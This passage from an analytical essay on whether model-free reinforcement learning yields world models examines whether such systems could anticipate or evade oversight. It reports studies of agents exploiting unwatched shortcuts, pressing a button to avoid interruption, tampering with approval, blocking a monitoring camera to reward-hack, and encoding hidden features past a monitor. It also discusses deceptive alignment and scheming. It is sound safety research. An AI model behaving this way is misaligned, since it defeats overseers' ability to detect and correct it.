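The weights used in the second step encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and the negative activation in the third step encodes that boxes can't move through walls. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model.

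To test their account, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recalculate those activations from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Directly changing the box and agent channels altered the agent's move as intended 88 per cent of the time. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

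This is strong evidence of internal prediction, because the agent represents where pushes would lead before it makes them, and its moves depend on that representation. But the model is partial. The weights encode how boxes move along routes, and nobody has shown that the network can predict the whole board after an arbitrary sequence of actions.

It is also unclear whether the network compares the consequences of different plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not, because they could find no separate estimate of each plan's value. The 2025 paper describes competition between routes, but the winner isn't necessarily the one with the highest return. The strength of a route doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. Shorter routes usually win because they connect to the box sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer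 of two paths.

Taufeeque and colleagues still call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The term fits only if competition between routes counts as reasoning about which route is better.

The DRC's design also makes this mechanism easier to learn. Its memory has a place for every square, and its weights connect neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

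### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A study of navigation avoids much of this objection because nothing resembling a map was built into its network. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensor, only the target's coordinates and their own position and heading. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. They were rewarded for getting closer to the target and for reaching it.

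The agents reached the target 95 per cent of the time in houses they had never visited. Their routes were about 63 per cent as efficient as the shortest possible ones, with failures taken into account. An agent with a depth camera had a similar success rate and an efficiency of 83 per cent, but it had trained on a larger set of houses.

The agents almost never succeeded without memory, and their performance kept improving until they could use about 1,000 past steps, in which they typically travelled 89 metres. A linear probe on the memory detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 per cent accuracy, and ten of the 3,072 activations were enough for 96 per cent. Since the agents had no collision sensor, the network had to derive this information from forward steps that produced too little movement.

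Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the memory held a map by letting one agent find its way to a target, then copying its memory into a second agent placed at the original starting point. The second agent did much better with this memory than without it, both on the same journey and in reverse. It also took shortcuts that skipped the first agent's detours. The researchers could decode a detailed map of the open space from the memory, but the detours were largely missing.

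The shortcuts are good evidence that the agent uses its memory as more than a record of past movements. The position readings don't explain the result either, because they give the agent's location but not the locations of the walls. However, the transplant doesn't show that the agent simulates a movement before making it, since a rule such as "turn left when the stored wall ends" could use the map without simulation.

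### Beliefs in networks trained to predict value

Value prediction alone can also lead a network to track things it can't observe. In *Emergence of Belief-like Representations through Reinforcement Learning*, Hennig and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks only to predict future reward, using tasks from animal experiments. In these tasks, a cue such as a smell was followed by a reward after a varying delay. In one version, one trial in ten had no reward.

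An ideal observer in this task would keep a *belief*, a probability for each hidden state the trial might be in. Suppose 10 per cent of trials are unrewarded, and in the rest the reward is equally likely to come at any of ten moments. If no reward has come after nine moments, the chance that the trial is unrewarded has risen to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53 per cent. A network that didn't adjust for the time without reward would overestimate the value of waiting.

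Hennig and colleagues could decode these beliefs from the networks' activations, but only when the networks were large enough. The networks had not been explicitly trained to represent the beliefs. The finding supports the idea that predicting returns can require information about hidden causes, but it doesn't concern planning. These networks chose no actions, so their training didn't require them to learn what different actions would do.

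### Learning across many tasks

A recurrent network trained on many related tasks can learn to adapt to a new one while its weights stay fixed, using only its activations. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way with a model-free algorithm, then tested it on the *two-step task*, which psychologists use to distinguish habits from model-based choices.

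In a simple version, the left button usually leads to a red room and occasionally to a blue one, while the right button does the reverse. Each room gives a reward with a probability that changes over time. Suppose the agent presses left, lands in the blue room by chance and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to press left again, because left was followed by a reward. A learner with a model of where the buttons lead becomes more likely to press right, because right usually leads to the blue room.

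With its weights frozen, the trained network behaved like the learner with a model. This does not establish that the network plans, because some model-free strategies can produce the same behaviour, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows. If the buttons always work the same way, an agent can learn the rule "after a reward in the blue room, press right" without predicting where a button leads. To rule out such strategies, an experimenter would have to change what the buttons do, or find and alter the network's prediction of the next room.

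*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik et al., 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate the optimal strategy, including choices between slot machines with unknown odds. An optimal player keeps track of how often each machine has paid, and the trained networks behaved almost identically to one. The researchers also learned a mapping between the internal states of the networks and the optimal agent, and found that each could approximately simulate the other.

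This suggests that training on reward can produce an accurate summary of the evidence about an unknown task. But only the slot-machine results directly concern model-free learning, because the networks in the study's other tasks were trained to predict. The slot-machine game is also so simple that the summary can be little more than a count of wins and losses for each machine.

### Success through local rules and memorised routes

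A high success rate alone is not evidence of an internal model. Wijmans and colleagues compared their blind agents with a hand-written rule called the Bug algorithm, which heads straight for the target and follows any wall it hits until the way is clear. Their version received a hint about whether to turn left or right at each wall. It reached every target without a map, although its routes were only 46 per cent as efficient as the shortest ones. The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls, so following walls may explain part of their success.

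Model-free training can produce even less than this. Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, and it memorised the shortest routes. Although it succeeded every time in that house, it never did in a new one.

An agent can also fail when the goal moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned a rule that earned the reward during training but didn't match the intended goal. This doesn't show that the agent had no model of the game, since it could still get past the obstacles, and an agent can use accurate predictions about its actions to pursue the wrong goal.

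The Sokoban agent also has clear limits. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on levels that required pushing boxes along a simple zigzag corridor. It solved every board up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, no matter how much computing time it had. In another level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. A general search algorithm with enough time would not make these mistakes.

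Some of these failures may occur because the network can't extend a route far enough, rather than because it lacks a model. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent then solved a 40 by 40 level. The original weights already encoded how boxes move, but longer routes were unstable.

### When internal prediction appears

The evidence is strongest for memory, because researchers have varied it directly. Blind agents fail without memory and improve with more of it, in line with Nayebi's theorem about hidden information. But this applies to tasks where the agent can't see everything it needs. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent with no memory between moves, and a probe could still decode its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5 per cent. When the whole board is visible, a network with enough layers can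 make a plan from scratch at every step. Memory then helps mainly by letting the network keep improving a plan it has already started.

Varied tasks probably matter as well. The agent trained in one house memorised routes, while those trained in many houses learned something that worked in new ones. But the single-house agent's coordinates also stayed the same from one run to the next, so the number of houses may not fully explain the difference. The Sokoban results suggest that the network matters as much as the number of tasks. With 10,000 training levels, a smaller DRC network did 33.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 6.5 for the standard network. Guez and colleagues measured only how many levels the agents solved, so their results don't show whether the smaller network relied on memorised moves or planned badly.

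The evidence that irreversible mistakes encourage networks to develop internal models comes mostly from one game, Sokoban. A single push can trap a box, so the agent benefits from checking its route first. If it could undo its errors, it could learn by trying things. The agent's early pacing and the harm from premature pushes both fit this explanation. But blind agents developed maps in houses where they could always turn back, so irreversible mistakes aren't necessary for every kind of internal model. A more direct test would be to train the same network on a version of Sokoban in which the player can also pull boxes, and see whether the path channels still appear.

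## Whether a system without a world model could anticipate oversight

The Sokoban agent represents where a box will go, but its environment has no overseers. To foresee oversight, a system would have to predict what its overseers will do and how its own actions will affect them. A system that predicts nothing might still behave well only when it is observed, but that is a different ability from foreseeing oversight.

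### Four abilities

Suppose an inspector sometimes visits the cleaning robot's kitchen and takes points away if the floor is dirty. The robot might do any of the following:

- It could *react to a familiar cue*, cleaning thoroughly when the inspector stands in the doorway and giving the floor a quick wipe when she doesn't. For this it needs only to have learned different values for the two situations.
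- It could *foresee unfamiliar oversight*. The owner installs a camera for the first time, and the robot cleans thoroughly because somebody may watch the recording. Past rewards never involved a camera, so the robot needs some prediction of what people do with one.
- It could *change what the overseer believes* by pushing the dirt under a rug. It needs to predict her reaction, unless earlier rewards have already taught it the habit.
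- It could be *deceptively aligned*, cleaning well throughout training so that its designers leave it unmodified and it can pursue a different goal later. It needs that other goal, along with an understanding of what training is and what would pass it.

### Reacting to a supervisor's presence

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the simplest ability. An agent moves around a grid, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing 1 point per step. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile. In half the runs a supervisor is present and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile, while in the other half there is no penalty. The agent can always see whether the supervisor is there, and the designers want it to avoid the tile either way.

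According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the shortcut earns 47 points without the penalty and 17 with it, while the longer route earns 41. The penalty applies only when someone is watching, so the most rewarding policy takes the shortcut only when nobody is watching. Leike and colleagues trained two model-free agents, Rainbow and A2C (a policy-gradient agent with a critic), and both learned this policy.

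Neither agent needed to predict an inspection. Four values are enough to choose between the routes where they divide: 47 and 41 when the supervisor is absent, and 17 and 41 when she is present. The networks may have learned more than this, but nothing in their behaviour suggests it.

The visible cue is essential because, if the agent couldn't see whether the supervisor was present, the shortcut would average 0.5 × 47 + 0.5 × 17 = 32 points, compared with 41 for the long way round. For an inspection probability q, the shortcut averages 47 − 30q points, which is more than 41 only if q is below 0.2. Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections as one possible remedy and compare them to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates always feel watched.

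Rare inspections require much larger penalties. If the supervisor inspected 1 per cent of runs, the penalty would have to exceed 600 points, and the agent would learn nothing from it until it had been penalised. An agent that took the shortcut in 100 runs would have a 37 per cent chance of never being inspected.

An agent that can see whether it is being watched will learn to behave differently only if its rewards also differ. *Parenting* (2019) tested an agent that learned from human feedback and received none when unwatched. After training with the supervisor present, it kept the same policy in 96 of 100 trials without her. In the other four, her absence changed the scene enough that the agent ran into a wall.

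Selection can produce the same pattern without any learning by the individual. In one simulated evolution experiment, a researcher tried to limit how fast digital organisms (small self-copying programs) reproduced by testing them separately and removing the fast ones. The population evolved to reproduce slowly in the test and quickly outside it. Programs that happened to respond to the test conditions left more copies, which is enough to explain the result. As in the gridworld, success depended on opposite behaviour in the two settings.

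### Misleading a judge without foresight

Reward can also teach a system to mislead people even if it doesn't predict what they will believe. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Random movements would sometimes bring the hand to that position, and good ratings would make it more likely to return. This would work even if nothing in the network represented the camera or the judges.

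Whether the hand deceived anyone depends on the definition of deception. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, cite an everyday account in which the agent presents something false, knows that it is false, and intends somebody to believe it. The hand presented something false, but its behaviour gives no evidence that it knew this.

Intent is harder to rule out. Ashton and Franklin argue that an agent can intend an outcome without planning it, much as people act intentionally out of habit. They start from a legal definition under which a person intends an outcome if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. In a trained agent, the reward could stand in for the desire, and a history of the action leading to the outcome for the belief.

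They concede that this may stretch the idea of belief too far, since an agent with no model doesn't know what its action might bring about. They therefore also consider a test based on disappointment, under which an agent intends an effect if it would see its action as a failure without that effect. A value function allows something similar, because the agent can register a lower return than it expected. But in the robot hand example, the agent couldn't tell from a low rating whether the judge had seen through the trick or was in a bad mood.

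This broad sense of intent may be useful to a court, but it doesn't give an agent foresight. Ashton and Franklin point out that without foresight, a model-free agent can't report what it is going to do, and that an instruction such as "do not lie" would be hard to convey to it. One remedy they discuss is a *shield*, a separate component that blocks forbidden actions, often using its own model of the world. They describe the agent as looking up each action in a fixed policy. That is accurate for a table of Q-values but too simple for the Sokoban network, which works out where pushes lead before making them.

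### The safety argument

The case that model-free training is safer rests on three claims:

1. Foreseeing unfamiliar oversight, deliberately changing an overseer's beliefs and deceptive alignment all require a model of the overseer or of the training process.
2. Model-free training doesn't produce such a model.
3. Model-free training can produce highly capable systems.

If all three were true, developers could build highly capable systems that were unable to anticipate oversight or deliberately deceive their overseers. Such systems could still react to cues and acquire misleading habits. But reward can strengthen a habit only after it appears in training, so overseers would have a chance to notice it, whereas a system that could plan a deception in advance might show no sign of it until the deception mattered.

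### Which abilities need a model

The claim that these abilities need a model is mostly right, although a system's behaviour may not reveal whether it has them. Suppose the robot has learned to clean thoroughly when it sees the inspector's face, and its network responds similarly to a camera lens. It would clean thoroughly the first time it saw a camera. This would look like foresight but come from a resemblance between two images. An experimenter would have to examine the network itself to distinguish this response from foresight.

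Deceptive alignment requires a world model more or less by definition. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger describes it as a system looking aligned in training because it is trying to, for instrumental reasons. He distinguishes this from ordinary dishonesty with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large business and must choose somebody to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help, sycophants, who want to please the child, and schemers, who behave well until they have control.

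The gridworld agent is closest to a sycophant, because it does whatever the supervisor rewards and shows no sign of a further purpose. A schemer has to know that it is being evaluated, how to pass the evaluation, and what it will be able to do afterwards.

Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train models on tasks so difficult and varied that a model can't do well without fully understanding what its trainers want. He doesn't claim that this understanding comes from any particular training algorithm. If he is right about those tasks, model-free training on them would also have to produce the understanding, or fail. His argument doesn't apply to a system that can do its job without it.

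### Whether reward training produces a model of the overseer

Model-free training can produce a predictive model. The Sokoban network, for example, learned how boxes move from reward alone. But knowing how boxes move doesn't help a system predict people, so it is more useful to ask whether predicting the overseer earns the system more reward. A system that negotiates with people would benefit from predicting what they notice and believe, while a robot that stacks crates probably wouldn't.

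If inspections are rare enough, an agent's competence also doesn't guarantee that it knows about them. For an inspection with probability 0.01, the recovery theorem's error limit at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, so the estimated probability could be zero. Value estimates can also miss the inspection when monitored and unmonitored states have the same value.

A very capable agent could therefore be unaware of rare inspections, but neither result implies that it will be. It might have learned about them from other experience. Language models, for example, are trained on a great deal of text about people and tests before any reward training begins.

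An overseer would also be unwise to rely on the agent not knowing about inspections. An agent is less likely to learn about rare inspections, but these also catch and deter fewer problems. Inspecting more often or penalising more heavily gives the agent more reason to predict the overseer.

### Whether a highly capable system could do without one

A serious objection to the claim about capability is that nobody could build a superhuman general system out of habits alone. Without a general way to predict people, the system would need a separate set of learned responses for each person it dealt with, and a huge amount of experience to learn them all. Learning once how people tend to think and applying that to strangers would be far more efficient.

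On this view, scheming isn't a separate skill that a designer could leave out. Managing a team and playing poker both require predicting what other people know and want, and a system could use the same ability to predict an overseer. Planning also improves decisions, so when the gains justify the extra computation, developers have a reason to add it even where training doesn't produce it, as AlphaZero's developers did.

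The objection is persuasive for general systems but much weaker for narrow ones. A controller for a cooling plant could outperform every human operator without containing any information about people. Kim and Lee's AIQI is general and predicts only returns, but it isn't a clear counterexample, because its guarantee sets no time limit and it may still contain an implicit model.

The claims about training and capability are therefore in tension. The more kinds of people and tasks a system has to handle, the more likely training on reward is to give it a model of people. The safety argument is strongest for narrow systems, which were already the least likely to deceive anyone.

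### What else deceptive alignment requires

An accurate model of the overseer wouldn't be enough to make a system deceptively aligned. The system would also need a goal that extended beyond the current training run, and it would have to distinguish that goal from the one its trainers intended, because otherwise it would have no goal to protect from training.

Sceptics argue that training is unlikely to produce a system that has long-term goals and also knows it is in training. A standard policy gradient with separate runs counts only the rewards within each run, so it gives no credit for behaving well now in order to gain something after training. Training also proceeds by small steps, and a small step towards either trait earns no extra reward without the other, so neither should develop for the sake of deception. If the system understands what its trainers want before it acquires long-term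 goals of its own, training can direct it towards what they want.

This is a good reason to doubt that deceptive alignment would arise just because it is advantageous. But long-term goals could also help a system finish long tasks, and knowledge of its own situation could help it use its tools. Each property might earn reward for these reasons, and the two could combine later.

Hubinger adds that a deceptively aligned model and an aligned one behave identically in training, so rewards based on behaviour can't tell them apart. Which one training produces then depends on which is easier for it to find. He gives the example of a network trained to distinguish blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. The network could use either colour or shape, but it reliably learns to use colour. He says researchers still understand these tendencies poorly, so it is hard to be confident about whether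 deceptive alignment will occur.

### How the algorithm treats interruptions

Systems can learn to resist some forms of oversight without modelling that oversight, and the choice of learning algorithm affects whether they do. In another gridworld from Leike and colleagues, the direct route to the goal crosses a tile where a mechanism has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the run ends. The agent can take a longer route and press a button that disables the mechanism, but the designers want it to ignore the button.

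An uninterrupted run on the direct route earns 42 points, and a run that includes the button earns 38. But an agent that gets held loses a point on each of the run's 100 steps, so the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29. An agent that maximises average reward would press the button.

A2C learned to press the button, and Rainbow didn't. Leike and colleagues had expected this from 2016 theoretical work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. Q-learning can be indifferent to interruptions that override the agent's action. Policy-gradient methods and Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, are not, although a simple modification sometimes makes them indifferent.

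The Q-learning and Sarsa updates differ in one term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there. Suppose that moving on from the interruption tile is worth 45 points, being held there is worth −90, and there is no discounting. Q-learning values reaching the tile at 45, the value of the best available action. Sarsa averages over what actually follows, which gives 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × (−90) = −22.5, so it favors the button. A policy gradient does too, because the low returns of interrupted runs count against the actions that led to the tile. None of these calculations includes a switch or a person who might use it.

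Q-learning's indifference to interruption also depends on which move the agent records when it is interrupted. The mechanism replaces the agent's chosen move, left, with a move up into a wall, so Leike and colleagues had to adjust Rainbow to update its estimate for "up", the move actually taken. If it had updated "left" instead, every interruption would have made the corridor look like a worse route.

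The same indifference can be harmful in other situations, since an algorithm chosen because it disregards interruptions may also disregard damage to the agent. In a third gridworld, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but drinking raises its rate of random exploration to 0.9. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it values the route to the gold as if it could still follow it. With Sarsa's update, Rainbow learns to avoid the flask.

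These results are less secure for large networks. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which studies interruptions among several learning agents, warns that a neural network may overfit the states that interruptions push agents into. The theory also describes which behaviour the update rule favours, but doesn't establish what a network would do if it had learned to plan with a model that included the interruptions.

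### Training on immediate approval

Another approach is to stop rewarding the system for anything that happens later. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed* agents, which at each step take the action that an overseer would rate most highly if she thought about it carefully. Her rating already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent can be myopic and maximise only the next rating.

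For example, pushing the kitchen door earns the robot 0.8 points on average at that step, and docking earns 2, so a myopic robot docks. But its owner knows that cleaning the kitchen is worth 10. If she adds 9 points of approval for pushing the door, the push scores 9.8 and the robot goes in, relying on her foresight.

Myopia doesn't stop the robot from tampering with the rating. Suppose a button adds 10 points to the owner's rating. She would rate working at 1 and pressing the button at 0, but the robot receives 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press it.

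Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval* to prevent this. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for a rating of the other. If the robot presses the button with probability p, it gets an average rating of 1 + 10p when it asks about working and 10p when it asks about pressing. Working is rated 1 point higher on average however often the robot presses the button, so the robot learns to work.

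Uesato and colleagues prove that versions of both policy gradients and Q-learning have this property, provided that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. Their version of Q-learning must also correct for how often the agent asks about each action, or it can learn to tamper. In a simulated three-dimensional environment, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided this and still did their task well. But in many realistic cases, tampering wouldn't change every rating equally. For example, decoupling wouldn't help if pressing the button made the owner approve only of pressing it.

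### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use immediate approval against *reward hacking*, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is aimed at hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a test now to score well on it later. At each step, the agent maximises

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

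where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an incentive to influence all of them.

They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

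- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its programs were better.
- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the summaries conveyed nationality indirectly through their tone, and the monitor rarely objected. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions.
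- An agent in a gridworld earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw this happen. With a long enough horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The model's loan decisions depended on nationality, which it conveyed only indirectly, but this indirect wording isn't good evidence that it learned to evade its monitor or foresaw the monitor's reaction. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's signal, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet it still did so only indirectly. They think the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training began.

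The gridworld result has a different limitation, which is that the agent in the main experiment was not model-free. It calculated its policy with value iteration, which uses the environment's transition function. MONA changed how far ahead the agent planned. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened that horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though there was often still a range of horizons at which it succeeded without hacking.

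How the designers produce the approval matters as much as the horizon. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. If approval depends on how things turn out, the reward for the present step again includes future rewards. The researchers recommend that the overseer judge whether a plan looks useful without seeing its results.

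### Predicting approval means modelling the overseer

An overseer's own predictions can bring back part of the same problem. In a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan raises an objection he credits to Richard Ngo. An overseer who imagines a plan's outcome may misjudge it, and her approval will then reward the plan.

An evaluator might approve a dishonest business plan if she correctly foresees that it will make money but not that it will do so dishonestly. She would have no reason to favour the plan if she foresaw neither, and she would reject it if she foresaw both. Lindner thinks this is uncommon when one person evaluates each step, because the early steps of a hack usually look odd. He agrees that it could happen if a prediction market gave the approval, because some traders might spot the profit and have no reason to mention how it would arise.

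MONA can also reduce performance, because an agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate may miss excellent strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA would have found move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players before proving brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for present systems and expect it to be most useful when overseers can no longer judge results reliably.

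The main difficulty for the safety argument is that an agent that works on varied tasks for a person's approval has to predict what she knows, what she will notice and what she values. That requires a model of the overseer, which the safety argument was meant to avoid. The agent can do without one if approval comes from a fixed rule, because it can learn the rule. A myopic agent only needs to compare its options, so its model of the overseer could be cruder than a planner's. But predicting which of two answers a person will prefer is enough to flatter her, and can be enough to mislead her.

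Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves this incentive in place. Within a single step, the agent still gains by making a human overseer think its action will turn out well. They suggest keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with methods that help the overseer judge it.

Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next token can produce coherent paragraphs, and that a model may pursue hacks that its reward training never encouraged. In the interview with Filan, Lindner agrees that MONA mainly addresses bad behaviour that training rewards. It offers less protection against a model that already has its own aims and behaves well during training to further them.

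## Language models: reward training on top of prediction

Today's leading AI systems are language models, and developers train them in two main stages. First, a network learns to predict text. Then developers give it tasks, score its attempts and adjust it towards higher scores. The second stage usually uses policy gradients and is model-free, but it starts with a network that has already learned to predict text.

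### Pretraining and rewards

During *pretraining*, the network reads part of a text and gives a probability to every *token* (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a story reads "The robot pushed the locked door and stayed in the" and the next token is "hall". A network that gave "hall" a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 gets 0.7. Weights that encode what happens when somebody pushes a locked door lower the penalty, so pretraining favours them.

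The texts also describe AI training itself, in papers on reward hacking, published safety tests and news stories about models that cheated. A language model can therefore learn, before it has earned any reward, that developers test models in staged scenarios. The cleaning robot could learn about its inspector only from the points she took away.

A transition function has to predict the effects of the system's own actions, though, and predicting text isn't quite the same task. In written records, thorough cleaning often comes just before an inspection, because people clean when they expect an inspector. A system that had learned only this association might wrongly predict that cleaning causes inspections.

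Many developers have used *PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) for the reward stage. PPO trains a critic to estimate returns and limits how far each update can move the policy. In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek introduced *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), which replaces the critic with a comparison of several answers to the same question.

### One GRPO update

Suppose a language model answers a maths question four times, and an automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, give the formula that turns each score Sᵢ into an advantage:

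Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the group's mean score, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the average of Aᵢ log π(answerᵢ), which makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

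To see the size of the change, suppose a single number θ sets the probability p of answering correctly, as it set the robot's probability of pushing the door. At p = 0.25, ∇log π is 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The gradient is

¼ × [1.73 × 0.75 + 3 × (−0.58) × (−0.25)] = 0.43

With a step size of 0.5, θ rises by about 0.22 and the probability of a right answer goes from 25 to 29 per cent. This example leaves out the limits that PPO and GRPO place on the size of such steps.

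The update doesn't involve predicting an environment. When a model browses the web as an agent, the pages it opens enter the network as input, but developers normally apply the update only to the tokens the model wrote, so the update doesn't train it to predict the pages.

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. That happens in about 32 per cent of groups when the success rate is 25 per cent, and in almost every group when it is one in a million. The reward stage therefore depends heavily on what the pretrained network can already do.

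### What rewards add to pretraining

A small experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows the division of labour between prediction and reward training. The task was to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers trained a transformer, the usual network for language models, from scratch on text that mixed many short answers with a few long ones that worked through the bits step by step.

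During pretraining, accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent, no better than guessing. When reward training began, accuracy rose immediately and the answers became longer. The network had learned the long method from the rare examples but seldom used it. Answers that used it were right more often, so rewards made them common. In this case, reward training mainly redirected an ability the network had learned through prediction.

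The result comes from an artificial puzzle with a known solution method, and it doesn't rule out that long reward training on varied tasks builds new abilities. But it means that a language model's improvement during reward training is poor evidence about what a network could learn from reward if it had never learned to predict.

### Agents that learn to predict before acting

Language models already predict the results of actions in text environments to some degree. The WMLLM paper reviews recent benchmarks and reports that these predictions are strong over short horizons but have limited reliability and consistency over long ones. Several groups have tried to improve these predictions by training agents directly on the results of their actions.

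*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a method in which an agent tries various actions and the network then learns to predict what followed each one. If the agent entered an invalid date while booking a flight, for example, the network learns to predict the error message. The same network later learns to choose actions. The paper calls this "implicit" world modelling because there is no separate predictor, although the network is explicitly trained to predict.

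In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the agent instead reasons about an action, predicts the next state and earns a reward for accuracy. The researchers train it this way with GRPO and only afterwards reward it for completing tasks. A model-free algorithm such as GRPO can thus train a world model, as long as the reward is for accurate predictions.

There is some evidence that learning a better world model first makes later reward training more effective. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) tested small transformers on a 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, where researchers can check exactly how well a network tracks the state. Networks that had learned to predict the cube's state gained more from GRPO, especially on harder positions.

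WMLLM rewards both acting and predicting at the same time. It searches for molecules with desirable properties, and the language model must predict a molecule's properties before an evaluator measures them. The reward for each step is

r = (1 − α) × score + α × accuracy of the prediction

With α = 0.5, a molecule that scores 0.8 after a prediction of accuracy 0.6 gets a reward of 0.7. A molecule that scores 0.4 after a perfect prediction gets the same reward, so a large α could favour molecules whose properties are easy to predict. Li, Ran and colleagues track the true scores separately. After 3,000 evaluations, WMLLM's best molecules averaged 4.39 on the benchmark, ahead of 4.21 for the closest rival, but the spread between runs was 0.13 for WMLLM and 0.22 for the rival. WMLLM predicts only the numbers that determine its score, so it is closer to a value function than to a model of chemistry.

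*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested whether agents trained to predict observations perform better because their predictions are accurate. In two text environments, the researchers trained some agents to predict the correct next observation and others to predict a mismatched one from elsewhere in the same environment. The agents trained on mismatched observations predicted 15 to 62 per cent less accurately than the others, but kept much of the improvement in task performance. Training had led the agents to consider more possible actions and repeat themselves less, neither of which required accurate prediction.

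In a third environment, a set of visual web tasks, even random rewards increased the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts by 14 per cent. Varied attempts raise that measure, so it may overstate the benefit for an agent that gets a single try. Still, an agent can act better after world-model training without having learned more about the world, so studies that report only task success don't show whether it learned more.

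### Reasoning about graders and monitors

Language models trained with rewards often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers evidence of what the models take into account. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, measured how often OpenAI's o3 model wrote during alignment tests that its alignment was being tested. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a stage of reward training aimed only at capabilities.

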